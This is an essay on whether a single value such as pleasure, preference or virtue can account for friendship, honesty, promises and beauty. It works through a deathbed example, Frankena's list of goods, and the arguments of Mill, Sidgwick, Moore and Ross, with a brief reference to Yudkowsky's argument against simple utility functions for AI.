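# Single-principle accounts of the good and the human values they leave out

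## Single-principle accounts of the good and the values they must explain

An account of the good is a theory of what is worth having or bringing about for its own sake. Some philosophers have held that only one thing is good in this way, and that everything else of value gets its value from it. Pleasure is the oldest candidate; others have proposed satisfied preference or virtue. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (Heathwood, 2015) opens with an early version of the dispute from Plato's *Philebus*, in which Philebus holds that pleasure is the good and Socrates proposes thought, intelligence and memory instead. People outside philosophy seem to value many other things too, including friendship, freedom and fairness, so anyone who defends a single principle has to explain these values as well.

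An ordinary example is a woman who has booked a week by the sea and learns, a few days before leaving, that an old friend is dying. She cancels the trip and spends the week at his bedside. In the spring she had promised him that she would come when it got to this point. On the third day he asks whether his brother is on the way. She knows the brother has refused to come, and she tells him so. The news hurts him, and he dies a few days later. She goes home tired and sad.

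What she did was good in several ways. Her company comforted him. He wanted her there and got what he wanted. He died knowing how things stood with his brother. She was loyal and honest, and she kept her word. Many people would also think the friendship itself was worth something apart from any comfort it brought. Most people would readily give several of these reasons at once. A philosopher who thinks that only one thing is good in itself has to choose one, and must then explain the others in terms of it, reject them or leave them out.

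### Final and instrumental value

The usual way to find out what someone takes to be good in itself is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example. Helping people in need is good because they then have what they need, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. We can go on to ask what is good about pleasure, but at some point the answer has to be that something just is good, because if each thing took its goodness from the next, there would be no source for any of it. The thing at the end of the chain has final value, which means it is good for its own sake. Things that are good because of what they bring about have instrumental value. Money is the standard example of something with only instrumental value.

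People can agree on every link in such a chain and still disagree about where it ends. A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only final good, will go from the woman's visit to her friend's comfort and stop there. Someone else will stop sooner, at "he was her friend", and deny that anything further needs saying. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for such disagreements in *Principia Ethica* (1903). It involves imagining the thing existing entirely alone, without its usual effects, and asking whether its existence would still be good. For the unwelcome truth, this means imagining the friend's knowledge about his brother without any of its consequences, including the hurt, and asking whether anything of value is left. The test at least gets people to answer the same question, but their answers differ, which limits what it can prove.

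A thing can have both final and instrumental value. The American moral philosopher William Frankena gives knowledge as an example in his textbook *Ethics* (1973), and he allows that most of what people do is good or bad in itself and also good or bad in its results. A trip to the dentist, for instance, is unpleasant but useful. So proving that honesty is useful because it keeps friendships going and spares people worse shocks later would not settle whether it also has final value.

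Philosophers use the terms for value inconsistently. Many write "intrinsic value" for the value a thing has for its own sake, which suggests that this value depends only on the thing's internal properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) reports that many philosophers now reject that assumption, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen therefore distinguish final value from intrinsic value. A letter from a dead man might have final value that depends on something outside it, since a woman may treasure it for its own sake and do so because he wrote it. Frankena, however, uses "final value" to mean being good on the whole.

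### Good, and good for someone

The week was probably not good for the woman, who missed her holiday and had a miserable time, but many people would still say it was good that she went. The first judgement is about welfare, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. The second is about what philosophers call good simpliciter, which is the goodness of a state of affairs rather than its goodness for someone. The two judgements can differ more sharply. For example, a villain's good health is good for him, but one may well think it bad that he has it.

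A philosopher can therefore favour a single principle about welfare, about the simply good, or about both. Heathwood gives Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, as an example of someone who does both. But someone might hold that only pleasure makes a life go better, and that it is also good in itself for pleasure to be shared fairly. That person accepts a single principle about welfare but more than one about the simply good, and an objection to their account of welfare may not apply to their account of the simply good.

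Philosophers dispute whether both notions are needed. Two recent critics, Richard Kraut and Judith Jarvis Thomson, reject the simply good as an independent kind of goodness, Kraut because he thinks that nothing can be good without being good for someone. Hurka (2020), in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, argues instead for keeping "simply good" and dropping "good for". He compares two arguments for a duty to promote only pleasure. The first starts from a duty to promote what is simply good and adds that only what is good for individuals is simply good. The second is shorter and reaches the same duty without mentioning anyone's welfare, so he asks what the extra steps in the first have added. Hurka could still describe the woman's loss by saying that her life contained less of what is simply good that week. The case does not depend on which vocabulary is right, provided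 that nobody infers "no good came of it" from "it did her no good".

### The good and the right

To decide what to do, a person needs a theory of right action as well as an account of the good. The best-known way of combining the two is consequentialism, the view that one ought always to do whatever will have the best outcome. Consequentialists therefore need to know what makes outcomes good. Hurka (2014) points out in *Value Theory* that other moral philosophers usually need to know this too. Most of them recognise some duty to produce good outcomes, even if it is only one duty among several. Some of the competing duties may also rest on claims about value. For example, a philosopher who thinks it wrong to kill one innocent person to save five may explain the wrong by appealing to the value of a life.

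A hedonist about the good need not be a hedonist about the right. Frankena names Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and moralist, and Immanuel Kant as philosophers who, roughly speaking, took pleasure to be the good but denied that an act is right just because it produces the most pleasure.

On a view like theirs, the woman could be obliged to come because she had promised to, even if no good came of it. Keeping promises would then matter in ethics without being part of the account of the good. For a consequentialist with a single principle, if keeping a promise has no final value, it matters only for what it brings about. Two philosophers can therefore agree exactly on what is good while one has much more left to explain than the other.

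### One value underneath, or several

Someone can believe that only one thing is good at the most basic level and still accept that friendship is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of pluralism. Non-foundational pluralism is the view that people choose among many good things, each of which may turn out to be good because it contributes to one deeper value. Almost everyone accepts this. Foundational pluralism is the view that there are many values even at the most basic level, so no single value accounts for the others. Monism about value is the opposing view that only one thing is good in itself at the most basic level. "Pluralism" alone normally means the foundational kind.

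Heathwood borrows Frankena's distinction between asking which things are good and asking what makes them good. The second question is a better way to tell monists from pluralists than counting the goods on a philosopher's list. A perfectionist, who thinks that a good life consists in developing human excellences, may list a dozen of them and still be a monist, because she thinks each is good because it is a human excellence. A pluralist will typically say that friendship is good because it is friendship and knowledge is good because it is knowledge, and that no shared feature makes them both good.

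The encyclopedia entry classes Moore as a foundational monist because he thought that all good things share a single simple property, goodness. Heathwood classes him as a pluralist because he thought that several different things have this property in their own right, the best being personal affection and the appreciation of beauty. Heathwood's classification is more useful for asking how an account explains the value of friendship, because Moore never tried to derive that value from anything else.

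The monist also has to show that the proposed value is a single value. "Well-being", for example, may be shorthand for a collection of goods such as health, pleasure and a sense of achievement. If so, a theory on which well-being is the only good is monist in name only. Pleasure raises the same doubt, since it is far from obvious that enjoying a proof and enjoying a hot bath are the same thing in different amounts. The philosopher Ruth Chang has described how making the one good simpler makes it harder to explain why choices feel complicated, while adding complexity to it brings the monist closer to pluralism.

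Monism appeals partly because it is simple. Once a monist has settled what the basic value is, much of the hard work is over. Some monists also think that a bare list of goods doesn't explain why the things on it are good. If pleasure and knowledge are both good, they expect the reason to be some deeper value that the two share. Pluralists reply that an explanation need not take that form, and that monists start from one basic value in the same way that pluralists start from several. When pluralists find something that seems good and can't be reduced to the values already on their list, they add it.

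A monist can stay close to ordinary life by using the distinction moral philosophers draw between the standard that makes an act or outcome best and the procedure a person should use to decide. Someone who tries at every moment to maximise good consequences will often produce worse ones, so by her own standard she may do better to stop trying. The monist can therefore advise people to treat friendship, honesty and promises as separate considerations, provided that doing so in fact brings about more of the one good. Frankena reports a related observation, the "hedonistic paradox" that people tend to find pleasure by pursuing other things for their own sakes rather than by consciously aiming at it.

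The fact that people deliberate as if there were many values is therefore weak evidence against monism, and pointing out that nobody at a deathbed thinks like a hedonist does little to refute hedonism. But the distinction applies only to what the woman should have been thinking about when she cancelled her trip. The monist still has only one answer to the question of what was in fact good about her going.

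### A list to test them against

To see how much that answer has to cover, it is useful to have the candidates in one place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value describes Frankena's list as one of the most comprehensive that anyone has suggested, and adds that almost any philosopher's view of what is good appears on it somewhere. Loosely grouped, it contains:

- life, consciousness and activity, along with health, strength, pleasures of all or some kinds, happiness and contentment
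- truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom, together with beauty and the experience of it
- virtue, love and friendship, cooperation, and a just distribution of goods and evils
- freedom, peace and security, achievement and power, self-expression, novelty and adventure, harmony within one's own life, and a good reputation

The "etc." at the end of Frankena's list strictly applies to the last item, on reputation and esteem, but he immediately adds that the items overlap and that others could be added. Some obvious candidates are missing. He deliberately left out religious experience because it presupposes the existence of God. According to the encyclopedia entry, the list also omits wildernesses and animal species, which some people value for their own sakes. Keeping a promise is missing too, though one could place it under virtue or decide that it belongs with the right rather than the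 good.

Frankena offered the items on his list as candidates, so a place on it does not prove that an item is good, and philosophers who reviewed them reached different conclusions. Sidgwick rejected everything except pleasure. W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher of the next generation, kept virtue, knowledge, pleasure and the just apportionment of happiness. Frankena thought that all the items could stay, but only if the *experience* of them is what is good. On his view, truth that nobody knows and beauty that nobody sees have no final value. He also held that an experience has to be satisfying in some way to be good in itself, although excellence of some kind can make it better than the satisfaction alone would. This demanding condition would make the dying man's knowledge about his brother good in itself only if he found some satisfaction in having it, and perhaps he found none.

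A reader who is sure that it was good to tell him, but is also drawn to the idea that only pleasure is good, has a conflict to settle. Most moral philosophers would settle it by reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the dominant method in the field. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, set it out in 1971. A person starts from her considered judgements, which are those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, calm, without a stake in the result and trying to get it right. She then looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement clash, she may revise either one, and she continues until they agree. In the "wide" version, which Rawls favoured, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, including psychology. A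 theory's fit is the degree to which it agrees with considered judgements.

A person may revise any of her judgements about what is good. A hedonist may persuade her that telling the truth only seemed good in itself because honesty so often spares people pain. Philosophers disagree about how hard it should be to persuade her. Some presume in favour of her initial judgements, so that she needs a good reason to remove friendship or knowledge from her list of goods. Others give those judgements no priority and allow her view to change radically, in something like a conversion. Even then, a principle changes her judgements only if she comes to believe it, however elegant it is.

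## Three ways a theory can lose a value

A monist can squash, disavow or omit friendship, honesty and the other values besides the one she favours. These are descriptive labels, not established technical terms, and a philosopher accused of one of them would probably describe what he was doing differently. Each also resembles something legitimate, so applying the label does little by itself to show that a theory has gone wrong.

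### Squashing and successful reduction

To squash a value is to treat it as nothing more than an amount of the favoured one. A hedonist does this if he says that the woman's loyalty to her dying friend was good exactly to the extent that it comforted the friend. He agrees that her loyalty was good, but thinks there is no more good in it to count once we have counted the comfort and any other pleasure or pain that followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how a monist can set this out in stages. Painting a picture produces some units of beauty, which produce some units of value, and reading a book produces units of knowledge, which also produce units of value. Beauty and knowledge are then only sources of value, and only the total value matters when we compare painting with reading.

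Reducing one thing to another often succeeds. Physicists explained the heat of a gas as the motion of its molecules, and nobody thinks this account leaves heat out, because it explains what people already knew about heat. For example, a sealed can may burst in a fire because faster molecules hit its walls harder. Once the average energy of the molecules' motion is fixed, so is the temperature. A hedonist who claims the same success has to show that fixing the pleasure also fixes everything good about a loyal act. If he can't, he has replaced the value of loyalty with something else instead of explaining it.

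### Disavowing and correcting a mistake

To disavow a value is to admit that people hold it but deny that it gives them a reason. A theorist might grant that the woman cared whether her friend knew the truth, as most people would, but say that she had no reason to tell him because the news only hurt him. This is franker than squashing, because the theorist admits that the theory conflicts with ordinary opinion.

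Many philosophers have happily conceded that their theories conflict with common sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, most hedonistic utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, have set out to reform common-sense morality. The entry names Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Sidgwick. Pointing out the conflict may not move such a reformer, because he expected it.

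Some values do rest on factual mistakes, and giving up such values is no loss. Suppose the woman had thought it important to hide the news because she believed that a shock would stop her friend's heart. A doctor tells her that it wouldn't, and she no longer sees any point in hiding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who use reflective equilibrium generally prefer to find such errors during reflection, when they have all the relevant theories in front of them, rather than exclude the mistaken judgements at the outset.

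In the original story, the disavower can't point to such an error, because the woman knew that the truth would hurt and that her friend could do nothing with it. If she was wrong to tell him, she was wrong about what matters, and showing that requires an argument about value.

### Omitting and limits of scope

A theory omits a value when it gives the value no place and offers no argument against it. Suppose a woman keeps a promise to visit a friend in hospital, and a researcher rates the visit by its effects on the friend's pain, mood and satisfaction with his care. If the researcher treats the total as the good the visit did, he leaves out the promise. He hasn't claimed that promises are worthless, and may never have thought about them. Omission is easy to miss because there is no claim for a reader to disagree with.

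Any theory has to leave some things out, and a philosopher can say openly which ones. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon does so in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His theory, contractualism, is roughly that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Everson explains in *A Unified Moral Terrain?* (2007) that Scanlon offers this as an account of one part of morality, which includes the duties to keep promises and not to kill, harm or deceive people. People also call it immoral to have no special concern for one's friends, to neglect one's talents or to destroy nature wantonly. Scanlon accepts that these judgements may be correct and says that the values behind them do not reduce to his central idea. His theory would therefore cover the woman's promise and her honesty, but not her special concern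 for her friend.

According to Everson, this limit helps Scanlon in two ways. Critics can't refute him just by finding a moral reason his theory doesn't explain, and he is less tempted to stretch the theory until it covers everything and explains very little. But he has to show that the boundary follows a real division within morality and isn't merely convenient.

A stated limit can also fail because the theory still affects the values it leaves out. Scanlon holds that reasons of right and wrong generally take priority over other reasons, and that this still leaves enough room for friendship. Purdy (2023), in *A Critique of Scanlon's Contractualism*, argues that he fails to show this, and that a contractualist may not be able to be a good friend. If she is right, people who follow the theory will have to put friendship second, even though the theory was never meant to explain friendship.

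### Holding the amount fixed

The comparison with heat suggests a test for squashing: hold the favoured quantity fixed, vary the other value, and see whether the judgement changes. The best-known use of this test against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experience they want.

Ross, in *What Makes Right Actions Right*, imagines that he could do as much good by keeping a promise as by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing. He says he wouldn't hesitate to think it his duty to keep the promise. If acts were right only because they produced the most good, he would have no reason to prefer either one. The promise is the only difference between them, so it seems to matter apart from the good that comes of keeping it.

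One objection is that the amounts of good aren't equal, because broken promises make people trust each other less. Ross can count that loss of trust and add enough good to the other side to make the totals equal again. But a reader's judgement may not adjust to match, because someone who has spent a lifetime seeing the damage that broken promises do may keep reacting to it even after agreeing to set it aside.

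It therefore helps to run the test in reverse too, leaving the promise in place but removing the good that fulfilling it would do. Ross's critic W. A. Pickard-Cambridge did this with a series of cases. In one, Chuck has promised to put a new string on Peter's violin, but Peter then falls ill and will never be able to play again. Most people would say that Chuck no longer has to replace the string, but Pickard-Cambridge thought Ross's view implied that he did. Ross answered that both men would have understood the promise to lapse in such circumstances. His critics can reply that they would have understood it that way because replacing the string would no longer do any good. Ross's version of the test suggests that promises matter apart from their results, but Pickard-Cambridge's suggests that how much they matter still depends partly on those results.

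Even a clear change in judgement doesn't settle what the other value contributes. Hurka discusses the claim that pleasure is good only when a morally virtuous person has it. Someone who believes this will judge a kind man's pleasure differently from a cruel man's equal pleasure, but need not think that kindness is good in itself. By Moore's test of imagining a thing alone, the kind man's pleasure isn't intrinsically good, because its goodness depends on his character. A looser view counts any goodness located in the pleasure as intrinsic, whatever it depends on. Both views are a problem for the hedonist, because he can no longer work out how much good there is from the amount of pleasure alone.

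### The direction of justification

Even if friendship and pleasure always rose and fell together, we wouldn't know whether friendship was good because it was pleasant. Everson's discussion of Scanlon contains a similar case. A utilitarian could agree with Scanlon about which acts are right, and that these are exactly the acts that can be justified to others. But the utilitarian thinks that we can justify an act because it is right, while Scanlon thinks that it is right because we can justify it.

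Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a test based on the direction in which people argue. *Fake Utility Functions* (Yudkowsky, 2007) responded to people who believed they had found one simple goal that would make a superintelligent machine safe. His broader claim was that human values are too numerous and varied to compress into a simple formula. One proposed goal was complexity. When he asked its defenders about a mother's love for her children, they replied that a machine with that goal would encourage mothers to love their children because the relationship is complicated.

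Yudkowsky objects that the defenders of complexity argued backwards. They praised complexity for leading to parental love, which shows that they valued parental love itself. Someone who valued only complexity would praise parental love for making the world more complex, and would add that the relationship would matter less if it became simpler. Yudkowsky compares the defenders' reasoning to a prosocial argument for selfishness. To show that complexity is the only good, they would have to show that the things we consider good are good only when they increase complexity. He suspects that people rarely make that argument because it persuades nobody.

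A hedonist makes the same mistake if he recommends his view to the woman by saying that hedonists make devoted friends. But hedonists can also argue in the direction Yudkowsky asks for, and often have. In the comments on *Fake Utility Functions*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that happiness is the best candidate he knows of for what everything good must have, since one can always ask what use a thing would be if it led to no happiness.

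Ord also distinguished what people aim at from what is good for them. A person with a brain malfunction might aim to have less happiness, less knowledge and fewer friends, and his life would go worse if he succeeded. Similarly, happiness might be all that is good for us even though we want much else. A hedonist who argues this way can reject the other values without denying that people hold them. Yudkowsky replied that he would refuse to have his brain rewired to enjoy an illusion of scientific discovery, and that he considered this an important moral decision. He asked why he shouldn't simply answer "No" if someone then told him that only happiness was good for him, whether he believed it or not. Ord thought that neither of them had yet given an argument about whether happiness is the only good, and he seems to be right. The direction test can show what a defender values, but he might be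 wrong to value it.

The best reply to the test is that the defender may be offering parental love as evidence for his principle. In reflective equilibrium, a principle gains support by fitting our considered judgements, and few of these are firmer than the judgement that it is good for parents to love their children. A defender who points out that his principle agrees with this judgement needn't be admitting that he values love more than the principle. Evidence and explanation often run in opposite directions, as when a doctor infers an infection from the fever it explains.

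Everson gives a more detailed example in reply to an argument by Derek Parfit. Parfit thought that if acts are wrong because a principle that nobody can reasonably reject forbids them, we can't also say that nobody can reasonably reject the principle because the acts are wrong. He compared saying both to holding yourself in mid-air by your own bootlaces. Everson's example is a theory of meaning for a language. One of its axioms might be that the name "Caesar" denotes Caesar. A theorist accepts the axiom because speakers use sentences containing the name to talk about Caesar, and the axiom explains why those sentences are about him. This isn't viciously circular, because what speakers say is the theorist's reason for believing the axiom, not what makes it true.

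Everson adds that the two explanations fit together in this case only because a language is entirely conventional. This weakens the comparison, since people in general can perhaps be wrong about what is good, while speakers in general can't be wrong about whom a name denotes in their own language. Still, the doctor's inference doesn't depend on convention, and the defender of complexity needs only the ordinary point that we can learn about a cause from its effects.

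If the defender uses parental love as evidence, though, he also has to count the unfavourable evidence, including every case in which more complexity seems worthless. Parental love is complicated, but so is a tax code, so a single match between complexity and value might be a coincidence. To guard against principles that match our judgements by accident, the philosopher Norman Daniels, a leading proponent of reflective equilibrium, asks for background theories that support the principle on grounds partly independent of the judgements it already fits. Finally, to pass Yudkowsky's test, the defender has only to accept that parental love would lose its value if it stopped adding to the world's complexity. If he refuses, he doesn't believe that complexity is the only good.

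### Looking for a substitute

The complexity example suggests another test. Yudkowsky points out that a machine looking for ways to maximise complexity, having found that the relationship between parent and child was complex, would still check whether anything else was more complex. We can test any single principle the same way, by asking whether it would have us accept a substitute that supplies more of the favoured quantity but lacks the value.

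Suppose the dying man's sight is failing, and the hospice offers to send an actress who can pass for the woman and is better company. He would be more cheerful, the woman could have her week by the sea, and nobody who would mind, including him, would find out. Hedonism seems to imply that the woman should accept, but most people would think it a terrible thing to do to a friend.

Ross gives a version with numbers. Keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good for him, while breaking it would let you produce 101 units for James. If the only duty is to produce the most good, you have to break the promise for one extra unit. Ross thinks only a much larger difference would justify that. To deal with the worry about trust, he adds a case in which breaking the promise would disappoint nobody. A dying man leaves his property with B, who promises to pass it on to C. C knows nothing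 about this, and D could make better use of the property. Ross calls it "outrageous" to give it to D.

Ross was arguing against ideal utilitarians, who thought that several things were good in themselves and that we should produce as much of them as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some defenders of this view have therefore suggested that keeping a promise is good in itself, or that breaking one is bad in itself. A monist can't add another basic value in this way without giving up monism. She can insist that we should accept the substitute, which philosophers call biting the bullet, but she then rejects the value she had claimed to explain.

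The monist may also say that people can accept a substitute and still regret what it replaces. This matters most for love, because people love particular individuals. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that parents shouldn't see their love as directed towards an "aggregate child collective", since they could then sacrifice one child for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hurka's reply on the monist's behalf. If you can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another, and you choose the ten, you can reasonably regret that the first person gets nothing. The encyclopedia responds that there has been no moral loss by the monist's own standard, because the total is as high as it could be. That seems right for Anderson's parents, since the monist has given them a reason to be sad about the exchange without giving them a reason to refuse it.

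A monist might add that good friends and parents don't think about substitutes, and that it is better if they don't. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, objects to the split this creates between people's motives and what they believe to be valuable. He thinks it is desirable for the two to agree. He also argues that people can't achieve what is valuable if they act from the motives that modern ethical theories recommend.

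### The moves in four accounts

The table below applies the labels to four accounts. Preference satisfaction is the view that the good is people getting what they want. The ancient Stoics held that virtue is the only good. Impartial utilitarianism is the view that people should maximise total well-being, counting everyone's equally, so it combines an account of the good with a theory of right action. "Truth" means knowing how things are, and "desert" means people faring as well or as badly as they merit.

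The entries give the usual move, but individual philosophers differ. Many squash a value in ordinary cases and disavow it when an example separates it from the thing they favour. The Stoics fit the labels least well. They held that things like health and good looks add nothing to the goodness of a person's life, and so disavowed them as goods, but they still thought a person has some reason to choose them. They called such things "preferred indifferents".

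| Account | Friendship | Truth | Desert | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Squashing: it is worth the pleasure it brings | Squashing when knowledge pleases; disavowing when it only hurts | Disavowing: undeserved pleasure is as good as deserved pleasure | Squashing: it is worth the enjoyment people get from it |
| Preference satisfaction | Squashing: it matters as much as people want it | Squashing: knowing matters if someone wants to know | Omitting: the account is silent on who merits getting what they want | Squashing: it matters if someone wants beautiful things to exist |
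| Stoic virtue | Squashing: true friendship is part of the life of virtuous people | Squashing for wisdom, which belongs to virtue; disavowing for other knowledge as a good | Squashing for acting justly; disavowing for the rewards people receive | Disavowing as a good: good looks are a preferred indifferent |
| Impartial utilitarianism | Disavowing: a friend's well-being counts no more than a stranger's | Squashing: it is worth its effect on total well-being | Disavowing: merit doesn't change how much a person's well-being counts | Squashing when it affects well-being; omitting when nobody experiences it |

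## Pleasure as the only good

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and usually that pain is the only thing bad in itself. Epicurus defended the view in the ancient world, and Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick gave it its modern form. Its starting point is hard to deny, since a man who has burned his hand needs no further reason to want the pain to stop. Hurka agrees that hedonists have a strong case when they call pleasure good and pain evil, but he rejects their claim that nothing else is good or evil.

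Hedonists also need an account of what pleasure is. On one view, pleasures are sensations that share a quality, pleasantness, which we can notice by attending to them. Perhaps we can rank enjoying a proof and enjoying a hot bath by pleasantness, even though they may not seem to share any such quality, just as we can rank sounds by loudness even when they differ completely in pitch and timbre. On a rival view, pleasures are whatever sensations people want to have just for how they feel. Hurka points out that this view leads away from hedonism, towards the idea that the good is whatever people want. The first view is therefore safer for someone who needs pleasure to be a single value.

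### Bentham's dimensions

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham listed seven dimensions for measuring pleasure. Intensity and duration describe the pleasure itself. Certainty is how likely the pleasure is to occur, and propinquity is how soon. Fecundity is the chance that more pleasure will follow, and purity is the chance that pain won't. Extent is the number of people affected. To judge an act, Bentham adds up the pleasures and pains it produces for each person and then adds the totals together.

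For the woman who spent a week with her dying friend, the sum would include several days of comfort for him, the hurt he felt at the news about his brother, and her own tiredness and sadness. Her loyalty and honesty would count only through their effects. Bentham accepted this kind of result. He thought pushpin, a simple children's game, was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. He could still rank poetry higher in practice, but only because a poem may go on giving pleasure for years.

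Adding up pleasures requires knowing how much greater one is than another, not just how they rank. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, whom Heathwood quotes, thought it foolish to say that the pleasure of a good cigar, increased 127 times, equals the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. A hedonist can answer that our estimates are rough and that we often make rough trades between pleasures. That seems fair, but hedonists also disagree about how much each feeling matters, which more careful measurement wouldn't settle. Bentham and Sidgwick treated a pain as exactly as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good. Others give pain more weight, or give extra weight to very intense pain.

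### Mill's two repairs

John Stuart Mill wanted to keep hedonism without accepting that a child's game like pushpin could be as good as poetry. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that intellectual pleasures are better than any amount of bodily pleasure. If all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures prefer one of them, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to, Mill counted that one as more valuable.

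Mill didn't make clear why his judges prefer intellectual pleasures to bodily ones. If they find intellectual pleasures more pleasant, then higher quality is just a greater quantity of pleasure. Mill then remains a monist, but he reduces the value of thought and learning to an amount of pleasure, as Bentham did. He also has to give up the claim that no amount of bodily pleasure could make up for the loss of intellectual pleasure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if the two are the same sort of thing, enough of the lower kind would seem able to outweigh the higher.

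Suppose instead that the judges prefer the intellectual pleasure because it uses their minds or suits their dignity, even though it is no more pleasant. Then using the mind adds value beyond pleasantness, and Mill has accepted a second value. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen reads him as a pluralist of this sort. The encyclopedia also describes a monist reading on which the judges' preference is what makes a pleasure better. But on that reading, the only value is that of being preferred, and Mill has replaced hedonism with a preference theory.

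A defender of Mill could say that quality belongs to the pleasure itself, just as intensity does, so Mill is still valuing pleasures as pleasures. But if two pleasures are equally pleasant and one is supposed to be better, the defender has to say what makes it better. If the defender answers that it is a pleasure of the intellect, he is appealing to something other than how pleasant it is.

Mill also revised the theory to account for virtue. He argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, and he knew that people desire virtue for its own sake. He compared virtue to money. People first want money for what it buys, but many come to want it for itself, and having it then becomes part of what makes them happy. Mill thought virtue could likewise change from a means to happiness into one of its many parts, so that someone who desires virtue for itself still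 desires only happiness.

Mill counted virtue as a part of happiness, and wrote that those who desire it for its own sake do so because it is pleasant to be conscious of having it, painful to be conscious of lacking it, or both. If this is what makes virtue a part of happiness, the good lies in the consciousness. A complacent man who wrongly thinks himself virtuous would then enjoy the same good as a man who really is virtuous, and virtue would not be a good in itself. If virtue itself is the part, the complacent man lacks something however contented he feels, and "happiness" names a collection of at least two goods, pleasure and virtue.

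The comparison with money makes the second reading harder to accept as hedonism. A miser desires money for its own sake, so by the same argument his hoard is part of his happiness, and few people would call a hoard good in itself. Mill distinguished the two cases by saying that the love of virtue makes people a blessing to others, while the love of money often makes them a nuisance. This is a good reason to encourage the love of virtue and not the love of money, but it rests on virtue's effects and does not make virtue good in itself.

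### Sidgwick's argument from separation

Henry Sidgwick was more consistent than Mill. He rejected Mill's differences of quality between pleasures unless they came down to differences of quantity, and he didn't think that desiring something proves it desirable. He argued for hedonism by elimination in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), book III, chapter XIV.

Life without any consciousness isn't worth having for its own sake, he argued, so the ultimate good must involve consciousness, though not every kind, since some consciousness is painful. Virtue can't be the whole of the good either. Benevolence, for instance, consists largely in promoting other people's good, so defining that good as virtue would be circular. That leaves pleasant or otherwise desirable consciousness, and some relations between a mind and its objects, such as knowing the truth, contemplating beauty and acting freely or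 virtuously.

Sidgwick then separated these relations from the feelings that go with them. Knowing something can feel exactly like being sure of something false, but knowledge adds a relation between the belief and the facts. He asked his readers to judge whether that relation was worth wanting by itself, and he thought it was not. He held that when we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he took from Butler, we can justify the importance we give to knowledge, beauty or virtue only by the happiness it brings to beings that can feel.

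He supported this with a survey of ordinary opinion, claiming that people tend to praise knowledge, beauty and virtue roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. People do admire research with no obvious use, but such research has often turned out to be useful. When someone pursues a virtue so far that it causes misery, people begin to call him a fanatic.

This is probably the best positive case for hedonism, because it doesn't confuse what we want with what is good. Sidgwick also admitted that a person may prefer the truth to a comforting fiction, even when she expects the truth to hurt more. He replied that she is then preferring a relation to the facts rather than one state of consciousness over another, and he thought this relation lost its appeal on reflection. He would have had to give the same answer about the dying man and his brother.

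This argument has a gap. Even if knowledge is worthless when nobody gets anything from it, it doesn't follow that all the value of *enjoying* knowledge comes from the enjoyment. Knowledge might add value, but only when some satisfaction goes with it, which is close to Frankena's view. Moore pressed this objection in *Principia Ethica*. He held that a whole may be worth more than the sum of its parts' separate values, and he called such wholes organic unities. He also applied Sidgwick's method to pleasure. A pleasure nobody was aware of would seem to be worth little, so by that method pleasure alone isn't the good either.

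The survey of ordinary opinion has a similar weakness. If knowledge and virtue usually bring pleasure, praise for them will usually rise and fall with pleasure, whether people are praising knowledge and virtue themselves or the pleasure they bring. To tell which, we need cases where the amount of pleasure stays the same while knowledge or virtue varies.

### Two worlds with equal pleasure

Moore's best-known case was an answer to Sidgwick, who thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if no one could ever contemplate it. Moore imagined one world as beautiful as possible and another that was simply a heap of filth. Nobody ever has seen or ever can see either of them. His argument runs:

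1. Neither world contains any pleasure or pain, or causes any elsewhere.
2. If only pleasure is good in itself and only pain bad, neither world is better than the other.
3. It is better that the beautiful world exist than the ugly one.
4. So pleasure is not the only good.

Hedonists reject the third premise, as do many other philosophers. Ross, who was not a hedonist, did not include unseen beauty among his four goods. Moore himself gave it very little weight by the end of *Principia Ethica*, and in his *Ethics* (1912) he held that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some feeling. The case is also difficult to imagine as described, because a reader who pictures the beautiful world imagines looking at it and may be reacting to the pleasure of the view.

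Ross offered a stronger case in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagined two states of the universe that contain equal pleasure, one in which everybody is thoroughly virtuous and one in which everybody is highly vicious:

1. The two universes contain the same balance of pleasure over pain.
2. If only pleasure is good in itself and only pain bad, they are equally good.
3. The universe of virtuous people is better.
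4. So pleasure is not the only good.

Ross expected hedonists to object that a universe of virtuous people and a universe of vicious people could not contain equal pleasure, because virtuous people do what produces the most pleasure. He replied that much pleasure and pain comes from nature and does not depend on anyone's character. We can imagine giving the virtuous people enough earthquakes and disease, and the vicious people enough good health and fine weather, to make the totals equal.

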